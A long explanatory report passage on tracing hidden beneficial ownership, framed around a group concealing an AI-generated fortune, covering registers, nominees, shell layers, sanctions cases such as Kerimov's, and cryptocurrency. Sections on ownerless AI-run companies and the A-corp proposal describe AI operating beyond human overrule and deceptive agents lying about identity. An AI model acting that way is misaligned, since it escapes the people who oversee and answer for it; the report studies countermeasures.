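A company can file correctly without the public being able to see who owns it. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2023), Advani, Poux, Powell-Smith and Summers studied the UK's separate register of foreign companies that own property. They found that essential information on the beneficial owners was missing or closed to the public for about 70% of the properties. Trusts were a major reason, because the authorities could see details about them that the public could not. Whether owners obey the rules matters less here than what they must disclose and who can see it.

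American reports under the CTA never went through a comparable test. Companies had to certify that their reports were true. GAO has audited who could use the database and how FinCEN protected it, but those audits don't establish how many of the 16.4 million reports named the right people.

### Whether registers change behaviour

The best American evidence comes from housing. Since 2016 FinCEN has ordered title insurers in certain areas to report the people behind companies that buy expensive homes without a mortgage. *Anonymous Capital Flows and U.S. Housing Markets* (Hundtofte and Rantala, 2018) found that all-cash purchases by companies fell by about 70% after the orders began. If that were right, a confidential report to the government would be a powerful deterrent.

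Later work undermines this result. Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi studied the same policy in *The Impact of Beneficial Ownership Transparency on Illicit Purchases of U.S. Property* (2022) and found no clear effect on purchases. Buyers may have thought that nobody would check the reports or act on them. The same belief could have weakened the CTA, because its database was also confidential and very few investigators searched it.

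The same three researchers found a stronger response in Britain, where the property register is open to the public. *The End of Londongrad?* (2023) reports that purchases by companies based in tax havens fell after the government introduced the register in 2022. Public access may explain the difference, but Russia had launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine shortly before, and sanctions gave some of the same buyers other reasons not to buy.

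Scottish limited partnerships, which had featured in several laundering scandals, had to start naming their controllers in 2017. Global Witness found that new registrations in the last quarter of that year were 80% below their peak two years earlier. Bad publicity may explain part of the fall, and some people probably set up another kind of company instead. A group with billions and good lawyers could easily afford to do the same.

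## Trace ownership through shell companies and companies run by AI

A registry search often ends with the name of another company. Suppose an investigator looks up the owner of a data centre and finds a company in a second country, whose shares belong to a trust in a third. The records may all be correct, but the investigator still has no human to question.

Such structures are usually lawful, so an investigator can't treat a hidden owner as evidence of a crime. As Nielson and Sharman explain in *Signatures for Sale* (2022), a report for the World Bank and the United Nations, a business group may contain hundreds of companies, and one that only holds a patent gives its directors little to do. Some owners also have good reasons to hide from the public. In *Anonymous Companies* (2022), Moon cites the backers of the first US abortion drug, Black business owners who expect discrimination, and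 survivors of domestic violence who sell online.

### Why each layer takes time

Police powers mostly stop at the border. Findley, Nielson and Sharman point out in *Global Shell Games* that a company, its owner and the agent who formed it may each be in a different country. The investigator usually needs an answer from one country before knowing which country to ask next. If three governments take four months each, the investigator waits a year, and the owner may have moved the money in the meantime.

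A name on the record may also belong to a nominee. Leticia Montoya, who worked for the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca, was a director of tens of thousands of companies. The firm paid her $6,000 a year and charged clients $150 a year for a nominee director. The Panama Papers, the firm's leaked files, exposed the arrangement in 2016, but six years later a company database still listed her at more than 16,000 Panamanian companies. An investigator who found her name on two of them could not have told from it whether they had the same owner.

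Nominees also have lawful uses, for example where a country requires a local director. The private agreement behind the nominee is what matters to an investigator. According to Nielson and Sharman, the real owner often keeps control through a power of attorney and a resignation letter that the nominee has signed but not dated. These papers can lead to the person who gives the orders, and a lawyer or formation agent may have copies.

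The nominee may know very little. A Canadian woman who received $100 for each of 200 directorships testified in a New York case that she did nothing except sign papers she got from lawyers. She had also signed blank powers of attorney, so strangers could act in her name without her knowledge. Because lawyers had organised the arrangement, legal privilege may have protected the files.

The person who sets up a trust hands assets to a trustee, who manages them for the beneficiaries. If the trustee can decide how much each beneficiary gets, nobody has a fixed percentage to report. An investigator would want the trust deed, any letters of instruction, and the name of anyone who can dismiss the trustee.

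Owners give up some control in exchange for this secrecy. A nominee director has a director's full legal powers, regardless of any private agreement with the owner. After the death of Ferdinand Marcos, the former dictator of the Philippines, his nominees apparently took over much of the money he had hidden in Switzerland. A group with a hidden AI fortune would have to trust its nominees not to steal or talk. AI could reduce the number of people the group has to trust by doing the paperwork for hundreds of companies, but most registries and banks still ask for a human name.

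### Ways past the layers

| Method | What an investigator can get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena or court order | Files of agents, lawyers and other firms within the court's reach | The firm may have collected nothing, or may claim legal privilege |
| Bank records | The people who can order payments, and where the money went | The investigator must first find the bank |
| Request to a foreign authority | Company, tax and bank files held abroad | Slow, and criminal requests usually need a suspected crime |
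| Leak | The files of many clients at once | Nobody can order one, and it may cover only one firm |
| Insider | The real arrangement, including anything the owners agreed orally | The person may be afraid, or may be involved |

Bank records are usually the best evidence of who controls a shell company. A nominee can sign the formation papers and have no further role, but somebody has to approve the company's payments, and a bank may have that person's phone number and login history.

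Prosecutors would often be unable to get information from abroad about a lawful AI fortune, because their requests need a suspected crime. Many treaties, however, let tax authorities ask for information relevant to someone's tax bill without alleging an offence. A tax inspector might therefore obtain information that a prosecutor could not, although confidentiality rules would limit who else could see it.

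Sometimes every method of tracing a company's owner fails. In December 2009, officials in Bangkok searched a plane and found North Korean weapons on their way to Iran. A New Zealand shell company had leased the plane, and New Zealand law required it to name only one director, who could be a nominee. In a later book, Findley and colleagues wrote that the people behind the deal were still unknown. One agent who forms companies told the researchers that "no information is taken, so none can be given." Pressure on an agent won't help if the agent never asked who the customer was.

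### Why a 24% owner can be in charge

When the investigator does have the whole chain, the next step is arithmetic. Suppose Maria owns 60% of a company called Alder, and Alder owns 40% of Birch, which holds an AI fortune of $10 billion. Multiplying the two shares gives her indirect stake:

0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24

Maria owns 24% of Birch, worth $2.4 billion, and falls just below a 25% ownership test.

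But Maria's majority in Alder lets her choose its directors and decide how Alder votes its entire 40% stake in Birch. If ten investors hold the other 60% in equal stakes of 6%, seven of them would have to vote together to outvote her. In practice, she could probably choose Birch's management.

The gap between a person's ownership share and their voting control can grow with each layer of companies. If Maria held 60% of a company that held 60% of a second, which held 60% of a third, she would own only 21.6% of the third (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). But she would still control it, because she would control a majority of the votes at every step.

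A test of control is meant to identify someone like Maria, but whether it does depends on its wording. Birch's bank might record only a chief executive Maria had hired, whereas the original rules of the Corporate Transparency Act (CTA) would have required Birch to report Maria herself. British law treats a majority owner of Alder as holding all of Alder's 40%, so Maria is well above the threshold. If Alder is also British, the register may list Alder as Birch's controller and Maria as Alder's, so the investigator would need both entries.

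When company A owns company B, B owns C, and C owns A, ownership percentages don't help an investigator, because following the shares leads back to A. Someone still signs the contracts and manages the bank accounts, and that is the person to look for.

### The experiment with company-formation agents

Tracing ownership is easier if the agent who forms a company asks for the owner's identity. Findley and colleagues tested whether agents do. They searched the web for formation agents in every country and found 3,773, 1,785 of them American. Posing as 21 fictitious consultants, they sent 7,466 emails to agents in 182 countries. In each email, they asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the agent needed.

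The researchers randomly varied the emails. A baseline version came from a low-risk customer, while others suggested a risk of corruption or terrorist financing. Some mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, and some offered to pay extra for secrecy. Each agent received at least two approaches, months apart. The researchers counted a reply as fully compliant if the agent asked for a certified copy of an identity document, and as partly compliant if the agent would accept an ordinary copy.

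The agents did not ask for proper identification in 48% of their replies, and in 22% they asked for no identity documents. One agent, replying to a customer whose profile suggested terrorist financing, offered to form the company anonymously for an extra $25.

The results by type of country were the reverse of what most people expected. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, give the average number of agents a customer would have had to approach to find one who asked for no documents:

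| Location of the agents | Approaches needed |
|---|---|
| Offshore financial centres | More than 25 |
| Developing countries | 12 |
| OECD countries (mostly rich) | About 10 |

American agents didn't reply to 2,336 of 2,996 approaches, perhaps because many serve only domestic customers. But in 274 of the 660 replies, or 42%, the agent asked for no identity documents, which is about one such offer for every 11 approaches. A likely reason agents in tax havens did better is that rich countries spent years pressing the havens to regulate their agents and did less about their own.

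Agents were also poor at judging risk. They were less likely to answer a customer who looked corrupt, but those who did answer were less likely to demand certified documents. An offer of extra money made agents much less strict. Telling them about the rules made no overall difference, although *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017), which used data from 1,639 firms, found that firms in tax havens did respond to a mention of international law. It again found agents in OECD countries less compliant than those in tax havens or developing countries.

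The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. The table shows the published percentages, which don't add up to exactly 100.

| Response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Certified documents required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Ordinary copies accepted | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| No identity documents required | 8.7% | 10% |

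About a quarter of the later replies required no documents, compared with 22% a decade earlier. The change is small, and the two groups of agents differed because the second search was more thorough and some firms, including Mossack Fonseca, had closed. The results are therefore weak evidence that agents became less strict, but they make it hard to argue that ten years of new rules had made agents much stricter.

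The 2022 paper also compared the first-round results with the strictness of each country's written laws. It calls the relationship relatively strong, but the reported r² of 0.17 means the laws accounted for only about a sixth of the variation between countries. The United States stood out because its agents performed far worse than its laws would suggest.

An agent who offered by email to set up a company might still have asked for documents later. The company would also need a bank account, and the bank would have to ask about its owners. But even a fully compliant agent might see only a nominee's passport. In the later emails, 14% of the agents willing to do business suggested a nominee or something similar without prompting. A group with billions could easily send ten or eleven emails, so an investigator should expect the bank, rather than the formation agent, to slow it down.

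### Companies without human owners

So far there has been a human at the end of the chain, however well hidden. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American law allows a company without one. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes the argument in four steps:

1. A founder creates a limited liability company (LLC) and is its only member, or owner.
2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement that commits it to act on the decisions of a piece of software.
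3. The founder transfers the software and the machines it runs on to the company.
4. The founder leaves, and the company has no members.

Through the company, the software could own property, sign contracts and go to court without becoming a legal person itself. It wouldn't need to be very intelligent. Bayern's examples include a program that buys and resells cloud computing.

The last step is the controversial one. Matthew Scherer, another legal scholar, replied that courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member had left. Bayern answers that the statutes support his reading, and that two LLCs could own each other if a court insisted on members. An operating agreement could also leave any remaining members practically unable to intervene. Only one state would have to accept such a company, because other states normally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs.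 But Bayern accepts that the state could regulate the company or seek to dissolve it, and that legislatures could change the statutes.

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts Bayern's legal argument and finds it alarming. He extends it to most types of company in most countries and predicts that companies run by AI would do best in crime, because they cannot be imprisoned. Governments, particularly in the United States, do not know who controls the companies they create, so they could not tell which ones had no human controller. If one state cracked down, a company could move its registration to another, and states that compete for registration fees have little reason to be strict.

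Bayern's essay is mainly a reply to Scherer. It quotes LoPucki's warning that the survival of the human race may be at stake and calls this reaction "honest horror". It postpones discussing the dangers, so it doesn't answer LoPucki's claim that governments couldn't detect these companies.

The original CTA would have weakened that claim, because even a new ownerless company would have had to name the person who filed its papers. Now that American companies are exempt, LoPucki's description of the United States is largely accurate again, except that a bank must still record a human manager. An ownerless company would have to find one, lie to the bank, or do without an account, perhaps by using cryptocurrency.

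A group that wants to use its fortune would have little reason to actually give up the company, since its members would lose their legal claim to the money. They would more likely keep control through the technology, using the software much as they would use a nominee. An investigator could ask the cloud provider who can change the software's instructions, who pays for the servers or who holds the passwords.

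### Who counts as the owner when AI decides

In May 2025 the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, considered how companies run by AI would affect the definition of a beneficial owner. It saw little new in a person using AI to invent a false identity or register companies in bulk, because that person is still in control. The same applies to a program that buys gold below one price and sells it above another, which only carries out its owner's instructions.

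The difficult case is an AI that makes decisions its developers can't reliably predict or control. According to the Tax Justice Network, a founder without technical knowledge who only pays for such an AI could not reasonably count as the person in control. This seems too generous to the founder, because someone who can switch off or replace the AI has control in much the same way as a shareholder who never attends meetings but can dismiss the board. The founder would probably own more than 25% of the company anyway.

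A gap appears only when no human owns the company and no human can overrule the AI. The group proposes to close it by also counting anyone who benefits from the company, especially financially, as a beneficial owner. Colombia's definition already includes benefits such as the right to dividends. The table compares the three tests in four simple cases.

| Company run by AI | 25% ownership test | Control test | Benefits test |
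|---|---|---|---|
| The founder owns it and takes the profits | Founder | Founder, if able to overrule the AI | Founder |
| Two companies own each other; the founder keeps the passwords and takes the profits | Nobody | Founder | Founder |
| Nobody owns it or can overrule the AI; profits go to the founder's friends | Nobody | Nobody | The friends |
| Nobody owns it or can overrule the AI; the company keeps its profits | Nobody | Nobody | Perhaps nobody |

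The last case matters for hidden AI wealth because a group that wants power doesn't need dividends if the company spends its profits on chips, lobbying and stakes in suppliers. A broad definition of "benefit" might include people whose plans this spending advances, but a registry clerk could not check that. The Tax Justice Network accepts that its test might require registries to collect details of companies' assets, bank accounts and payments, far more than they collect now.

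*AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), an August article in ACAMS Today, a magazine for anti-money-laundering specialists, takes a simpler approach. Its author, Andres Knobel, leads the Tax Justice Network's work on beneficial ownership, so the two pieces are not independent. He wants every company to have at least one human who is legally responsible for it. That person might have to live in the country and appear in person at a police station or bank when the company is formed and whenever its ownership changes. He would suspend online company formation until officials can reliably detect fake videos.

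Requiring founders to appear in person would stop an AI from registering companies with invented people, but it would also slow down ordinary founders. It would conflict with an EU directive that requires member states to offer online formation for at least some private companies. Knobel acknowledges that an AI could hire a nominee to attend. Even so, investigators would have a witness who could say who hired them, and a nominee who is liable for the company's conduct might ask more questions before agreeing.

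### The A-corp proposal

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company for AI agents, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. The proposal is mainly meant to help people who are defrauded or injured by an AI agent find out whose agent it was. It could also help expose hidden AI wealth, because owners would have to disclose who they are when they form an A-corp. A later change of ownership would take effect only once it was publicly recorded, as with land.

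Enforcement would rely on digital keys. Each A-corp would have a secret key that its managing AI would use to sign contracts and payments. That AI could give other AIs more limited permissions, such as permission to spend up to $100. A public registry would hold the matching public keys, so a bank or supplier could check within milliseconds that an order was genuine and that the agent had authority to place it. Each signature would also leave a record, so an investigator could trace a payment through the chain of permissions to the A-corp and then to its human owner.

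Arbel and colleagues don't expect people to adopt this voluntarily. Deceptive agents could lie about their identity, money launderers and their business partners both prefer secrecy, and other sellers may choose not to ask. Accident victims never chose to deal with the AI. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law eventually to require an A-corp for AI agents that take significant actions in public, and to make businesses check agents' credentials. A business that failed to check could share liability for the harm. Unregistered agents could lose access to the financial system, and anyone who presented false credentials could face criminal charges.

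Argentina is considering a looser version of the idea. President Javier Milei sent the Senate a bill in May to create a category of AI-operated company (PYMNTS, *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, 2026). At a Senate committee hearing in June, the minister for deregulation defended the bill against concerns about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, 2026). The bill was still under debate in late September (iProfesional, *Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin empleados y genera alerta*, 2026).

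The bill would require an automated company to say in its charter that it is automated, put "Automatizada" in its name and pay for harm its AIs cause. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the A-corp's inventors, criticises the bill for providing no digital keys, no registry to check them against and no disclosure of beneficial owners, so a victim might not know which company to sue. The label would at least let an investigator list the companies that admit to being automated, which LoPucki thought governments could not do.

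An A-corp registry would give investigators more than that, because a search for one owner's name should find all of that person's A-corps, as with the original CTA database. The signed payments would also show which agent placed an order. It is less clear how much outsiders would see. Arbel and colleagues want ownership changes on the public record, but they also compare the system to a credit card, where the shop checks the card and the customer's identity normally stays with the bank.

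The proposal also has the same weaknesses as existing registries. The disclosed owner could be a nominee, and a digital signature proves only that someone had the right key. Under the proposal, registration and capital costs should discourage people from creating an A-corp for every task, but a group with billions could easily afford them. If only some countries adopted the rules, the group could register elsewhere, unless foreign companies had to meet the same standard before they could trade. The proposal also includes a lighter version limited to high-risk areas such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure, which might not cover an order for AI chips.

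A hidden group could probably avoid the whole system by using a person as a front for the AI. The rules would not apply to people who act for themselves, and an ordinary company could have an employee approve whatever the AI recommends. A supplier receiving that employee's order would see a normal human customer. An investigator would need the company's internal logs or the employee's cooperation to show that the employee only clicks "approve".

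## Test whether sanctions would freeze the money

Banks and other firms check for people already on a government sanctions list, so a group that nobody suspects will produce no match, however rich it is.

Sanctions would affect such a group only through somebody else. It might take money from a sanctioned investor, sell its services to a sanctioned customer, use a sanctioned bank or receive cryptocurrency from a sanctioned wallet. An investigator should therefore check the group's business partners as well as its members. Even a small sanctioned investor could give OFAC, the US sanctions office, a reason to demand the company's records.

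### From a listing to a frozen account

OFAC designates someone by adding them to its main list, the List of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (SDN list). Americans and American companies must then block any of that person's property they hold. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Russian Military Supply Chain, Kremlin-linked Networks, and Elites* (2022) explains that they also may not provide that person with goods or services. If OFAC listed an AI group, American cloud companies and chip sellers would have to stop serving it, which might hurt it more than losing a bank account.

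Banks use software to compare the names of customers and payment parties with the sanctions list. An employee reviews possible matches, since many people share a name. If a match is real, the bank freezes the money and reports it to OFAC within ten business days. The owner still owns the money but needs a licence from OFAC to use it. Licences can be very specific. An opinion from the D.C. Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington, mentions one that let a listed United Nations expert, Francesca Albanese, maintain and sell her family's condominium.

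OFAC can fine a firm for dealing with a listed person even if the firm didn't know it was doing so, though intent affects the size of the fine. This strict liability gives firms a reason to look beyond the names on a form. But Gracetown, a New York property manager, has sued over a $7.1 million penalty, contesting how OFAC imposes fines. Arnold & Porter's *Gracetown, Inc. Challenges OFAC's $7.1 Million Penalty in Court* (2026) says the company's constitutional arguments could change OFAC's procedures.

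### The 50 Percent Rule

A listed person's companies are often missing from the list. Under the 50 Percent Rule in OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property and Interests* (2014), an unlisted company is still blocked if blocked persons together own at least 50% of it, directly or indirectly.

Suppose one sanctioned investor owns 30% of a company and another owns 20%. Their stakes add up to 50%, so American firms must treat the whole company as blocked, including the half that belongs to other people. If the second investor owned 19%, the total would be 49%, and the company could keep operating, though the two stakes would still be frozen.

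A blocked company counts as a blocked person, so the block passes down a chain of majority-owned companies. In the earlier chain of three companies, each 60% owned by the one above, Maria's share of the last was only 21.6%, but all three would be blocked if OFAC listed her.

The rule works less well when Maria owns 60% of Alder and Alder owns 40% of Birch, the company with the $10 billion AI fortune. Alder and its stake in Birch, worth about $4 billion, would be blocked. Birch itself could keep doing business unless other listed people owned at least another 10% of it.

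Maria can probably choose Birch's management, but under most US programmes control alone doesn't block a company. OFAC advises caution in dealing with such companies and may list them separately. It can also block particular assets in which a listed person has an interest "of any nature whatsoever", including a future or indirect one, so a listed person who owns nothing on paper can still have a blocked interest. In *The 50% Rule Is Dead, Long Live the 50% Rule*, the lawyers Alpert and Zhang describe the rule as the minimum that firms should check.

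### European tests of ownership and control

The EU and UK give control a larger role. Mayer Brown (2024) lists the EU's signs of control, including the power to appoint most of the board, the right to use the company's assets and the right to exercise a dominant influence. Until July 2024, EU guidance set the ownership threshold at more than 50%. Akin Gump's *EU Publishes New Best Practices Guidance, including Updated Ownership Test* (2024) reports that it is now 50% or more, and Mondaq's *Brussels Regulatory Brief Summer 2024* (2024) adds that the guidance covers combined holdings.

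In Britain, a listed person's asset freeze extends to a company if the person holds more than 50% of its shares or votes, or can appoint or remove the board. The freeze also applies if the person could get the company to follow their wishes, even if they have never tried. TLT's *Understanding the UK's ownership and control test* calls this hypothetical control the most controversial part of the test.

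| Listed person's position | US | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns exactly 50% | Company blocked | Counts as owned | Depends on control |
| Owns 30%, and another listed person owns 30% | Company blocked | Guidance favours adding the stakes | Stakes not normally added; depends on control |
| Owns 10% but can appoint most of the board | Stake blocked, but not the company on this ground alone | Counts as controlled | Counts as controlled |

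The British test has the best chance of catching Maria at Birch, but it is hard to apply. OFSI, the UK sanctions office, received 42 responses and reported in *Call for evidence on ownership and control in financial sanctions regulations* (2026) that firms had more trouble with control than with ownership. *OFSI publishes insights from call for evidence on ownership and control* (O'Kane, 2026) lists trusts among the recurring problems and reports that firms found it costly to assess control with limited information. The government may adopt the 50%-or-more threshold and start adding stakes together, but Kingsley Napley (2026) expects the control test to stay broad because ministers consider it essential against evasion.

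### Suleiman Kerimov's Delaware trust

The Russian billionaire Suleiman Kerimov held American investments much like those a hidden AI group might want, including stakes in data centres and self-driving technology. OFAC had sanctioned him by name, yet more than $1 billion remained unfrozen for four years.

In the summer of 2016, managers of GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm focused on AI and robotics, visited Kerimov at his estate in France. They showed him prototypes from an American company, which ICIJ's *Venture capital firm hit with $216 million penalty for egregious violations* (2025) identifies as Luminar, a maker of equipment for self-driving cars. That September he invested $20 million, which went from a Guernsey partnership called Prosperity to a Delaware company that GVA had created for the investment. In July 2017 his side set up Heritage Trust in Delaware to hold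 his US assets.

OFAC listed Kerimov on 6 April 2018 as a Russian government official. His American property was legally blocked from that day, but the people managing it didn't freeze it. According to OFAC's June 2025 penalty notice (OFAC 2025), GVA's lawyers wrongly concluded that Prosperity was not blocked, since no listed person formally owned half of it. They did warn that Kerimov must have no part in any sale, even indirectly. GVA kept dealing with his nephew, Nariman Gadzhiev, knowing that he represented Kerimov.

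In December 2018 GVA agreed to a transfer of the stake, then valued at $18.5 million, from Prosperity to Definition Services, a company in the British Virgin Islands. Heritage Trust owned both companies, so the transfer changed only the name on the investment. GVA tried to sell the stake in 2019 and again in 2020, but both sales fell through.

Luminar then went public, and by April 2021 the investment was worth as much as $436 million. GVA prepared to distribute the shares as soon as a temporary ban on selling them ended in June, opening accounts at local banks and working out who would get what. It planned to give Definition $18.5 million, while Definition claimed the full value.

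That April, OFAC learned that someone was about to transfer shares, allegedly for the benefit of a blocked person. OFAC has not said who told it. Several people outside Kerimov's circle could have known about the planned payout, because it had involved banks and set off a quarrel over hundreds of millions of dollars. OFAC traced the shares up to Heritage Trust, and on 23 June 2022 it notified the trust that its assets, worth about $1.3 billion, were blocked. The public announcement a week later put the amount at over $1 billion, according to Axios' *U.S. blocks $1B in Delaware trust tied to Russian oligarch* (2022).

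| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| Kerimov's listing to OFAC's tip about the shares | 3 years |
| Tip to the blocking notice | About 14 months |
| Listing to the blocking notice | 4 years and 2½ months |

OFAC found that the trust had been about to sell everything and move the money abroad, so the block nearly came too late. In November 2022 OFAC also listed Kerimov's wife, his three adult children, Gadzhiev and a number of financial advisers and companies. It had subpoenaed GVA in June 2021, a year before the block, and that October GVA certified that the 173 documents it had produced were a complete answer. Two years later, facing a penalty, GVA found about 1,300 more. OFAC fined it $215,988,868, the legal maximum, of which just under $2 million was for the incomplete answer.

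Kerimov's family disputes the central finding. Kuncha Kerimova, who formally set up the trust, sued OFAC in 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *OFAC Wrongly Accused US Trust of Aiding Sanctioned Russian Oligarch, Lawsuit Says* (2025). She says that the money was hers, that she meant it for her descendants and that the trust agreement barred Kerimov from receiving any of it. She also says she could not contest the block, because OFAC's delisting procedure covers only people and entities on its list and the trust was never on it. She confirms that the managers planned to move the assets to a foundation in Liechtenstein, but says a general licence allowed this.

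By February 2026 Luminar was bankrupt, but the stake of about 5% was still frozen, and the company needed OFAC's permission to cancel it, according to Global Sanctions' *US company seeks OFAC licence to continue with restructuring* (2026).

### Clean screening results at a data-centre fund

Kerimov's money also went into American data centres, the kind of asset an AI group would probably want most. According to a settlement published in December (OFAC, 2025), Definition promised $25 million in September 2017 to a data-centre fund managed by the Chicago firm IPI Partners. It promised another $25 million in March 2018, eight days before OFAC listed Kerimov.

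After the listing, IPI took many of the steps a compliance manual would recommend. It ran the other names in the investment documents through a well-known screening service and found no matches. It obtained a written statement that Kerimov had no connection with Definition or its owners. Specialist lawyers advised IPI that it had no duty to block the account because Kerimov didn't formally own half of Definition. IPI then made or received 51 payments for the investment between July 2018 and June 2022.

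The software had worked correctly, since Definition and Gadzhiev were not yet on the list. But a senior IPI figure knew that Gadzhiev spoke for Kerimov and had spent an afternoon with Kerimov at his estate in Nice. IPI never told its lawyers about this. The lesson for investigators is to ask the people who raised the money whom they met, because the documents may name only companies.

A week after the IPI settlement, OFAC (2025) announced another, with an American lawyer and former government official who had served as fiduciary of a sanctioned oligarch's family trust. OFAC doesn't name the oligarch, but the dates and details match Kerimov's case. The lawyer had relied on advice from several law firms but still faced 122 apparent violations.

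| Who paid | What OFAC concluded | Starting penalty | Final amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVA Capital | Managers knew the money was Kerimov's and broke the rules wilfully | $215,988,868 | $215,988,868 |
| IPI Partners | Had reason to know it was dealing with Kerimov indirectly | $14,356,690 | $11,485,352 |
| The trust's fiduciary | Relied on legal advice but should have known better | $6,245,136 | $1,092,000 |

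These fines give investment firms and trustees a strong reason to ask about a listed person's relatives and advisers. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) describes warning signs, such as transfers to family members, needlessly complicated structures and sales close to the date of a listing. For example, Vladimir Potanin, another Russian billionaire, transferred a Cypriot company to four foundations, each for the benefit of one of his minor children. OFAC concluded that he still had an interest and stopped the foundations' money from passing through American banks.

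The guidance applies when a listed person is known to have owned the property before. A company whose owners have never been listed could show several of the same warning signs without giving anyone a reason to block it.

### How much hidden property sanctions find

There is little direct evidence on whether sanctions would freeze hidden AI wealth. Hansler's *Treasury blocks $1 billion in Delaware trust tied to Russian oligarch* reports that the US and its allies froze over $30 billion of sanctioned Russians' assets in about 100 days in 2022. That shows how much governments can freeze when they make it a priority. It doesn't give a success rate, because nobody knows how much those people owned in total, and some of the $30 billion was probably never well hidden.

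Enforcement cases, by contrast, describe hidden assets in detail, but only those that OFAC eventually found, so the average concealment may last longer than Kerimov's. On the other hand, OFAC publishes cases partly to warn other firms and may choose the more striking ones. Kerimov's four years therefore show only that a long delay is possible, even when the government knows whom it is looking for. An unlisted AI group would have a further advantage because nobody would be looking for it.

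### Could a government list the group?

Once someone had identified the group, the US government could consider listing its members. OFAC usually acts under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which requires the President to first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. An executive order then sets out who can be listed, and OFAC needs evidence that the target fits. The property must also belong to a foreign country or its nationals (D.C. Circuit, 2025).

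The closest existing sanctions programme targets malicious cyber activity. Executive Order 13694, issued by President Obama in 2015, covers hacking from abroad that seriously threatens the United States, for example by damaging critical infrastructure or stealing money or trade secrets on a large scale. An amendment in June 2025 limited its listings to foreign persons. A foreign group that used AI to rob banks or steal a rival's model would be a natural target, but one that made its money through lawful trading would not.

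To sanction lawful traders, the President would probably have to declare a new emergency about concentrated AI power. Courts might well accept that. IEEPA requires sanctions to "deal with" the declared threat, which a federal court called "a low bar" in *Vassiliades v. Blinken*. But the threat must be foreign. In a 2026 ruling on another sanctions listing, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quoted the Supreme Court's description of IEEPA as a law for "significant foreign threats".

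This leaves an all-American group with American assets largely out of reach, even if it is the more dangerous one. A group with foreign members could not protect itself by registering its companies in Delaware, since Heritage Trust was a Delaware trust too. If two of the five partners, who own 20% each, are foreigners and OFAC lists both, their 40% would be frozen, but the company could keep operating for the three Americans. If three were listed foreigners, they would own 60% and the whole company would be blocked.

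An American group that hides behind offshore companies might make itself easier to sanction, because a company formed in the British Virgin Islands is a foreign person even if Americans own it. OFAC could probably block that company's property if it met the criteria of an executive order. Otherwise the government would have to rely on ordinary criminal and civil law, which would usually mean proving an offence. This limit on sanctions also protects people whom a government might want to list for political reasons.

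### How long a listing takes

Designations follow no fixed timetable. OFAC must first assemble evidence that would survive a court challenge, but it can then act without warning the target, and the block applies immediately. It listed Potanin's four foundations in June 2024, 18 months after Potanin himself. It listed Kerimov's nephew more than four and a half years after Kerimov, although by then it had known about the shares for only 19 months. A government that had already investigated an AI group thoroughly could presumably move much faster.

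Getting off the sanctions list is slow. Kamaluddin Nabizada, whom the US listed in May 2022 for allegedly financing an Iranian force, asked OFAC to reconsider that October. Global Sanctions' *US District Court rejects Afghan sanctions delisting application* (2026) reports that OFAC refused in 2024 and that he lost in court in 2026. Courts rarely intervene. In May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered a halt to Albanese's designation, apparently the first such order based on the substance of a challenge. A group that planned to turn its money into power within a year or two could therefore lose its chance even if it eventually won its case.

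## Follow money held in cryptocurrency

Blocking works because a bank or broker holds the property and obeys the order to freeze it. Suppose the five partners move $2 billion of trading profits into bitcoin and keep the passwords themselves. No firm holds the money, so OFAC can't order one to freeze it. An investigator could trace the coins on bitcoin's public ledger without knowing who owned them.

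### What a private wallet hides

A cryptocurrency wallet manages addresses, the strings of letters and digits where coins are held. Each address has a private key, and whoever has the key can move the coins. An exchange or another firm can run a wallet for a customer, or people can run their own "unhosted" wallet, as the US Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint In Rem* (2025) calls it. People can create an unhosted wallet without opening an account, so no firm has to ask for their passport.

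Bitcoin and most other large cryptocurrencies permanently record the amount, time and addresses of each payment on a public ledger, or blockchain. Unlike the ledger, bank records include names, but an investigator needs legal authority to see them. Once somebody connects a single address to a person, years of that person's payments may become readable.

| Holding | Who can stop a payment | What the investigator can get |
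|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin in a private wallet | Only someone who has the key | Amounts, times and addresses, but no name |
| Coins held at an exchange | The exchange | The customer's file, with legal authority |
| Stablecoins in a private wallet | The issuer | Amounts, times and addresses; perhaps the name of the first buyer |

### Firms that have to ask for a name

US law treats a cryptocurrency exchange as a money transmitter, so it must identify its customers and report suspicious activity, but the CDD rule's tests for identifying a company's owners don't apply to it. A large exchange would probably still ask who owned a corporate customer before accepting $2 billion. FinCEN's guidance also applies the travel rule to exchanges, although the agency has withdrawn its proposal to write this into the regulation.

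EU law is stricter about private wallets. Since the end of 2024, European crypto firms have had to check that a customer controls a private wallet they claim to own if they move more than €1,000 to or from it. Firms must also send the payer's and recipient's details with every transfer between firms, whatever the amount. From July 2027, EU law will ban accounts that use coins designed to hide payments.

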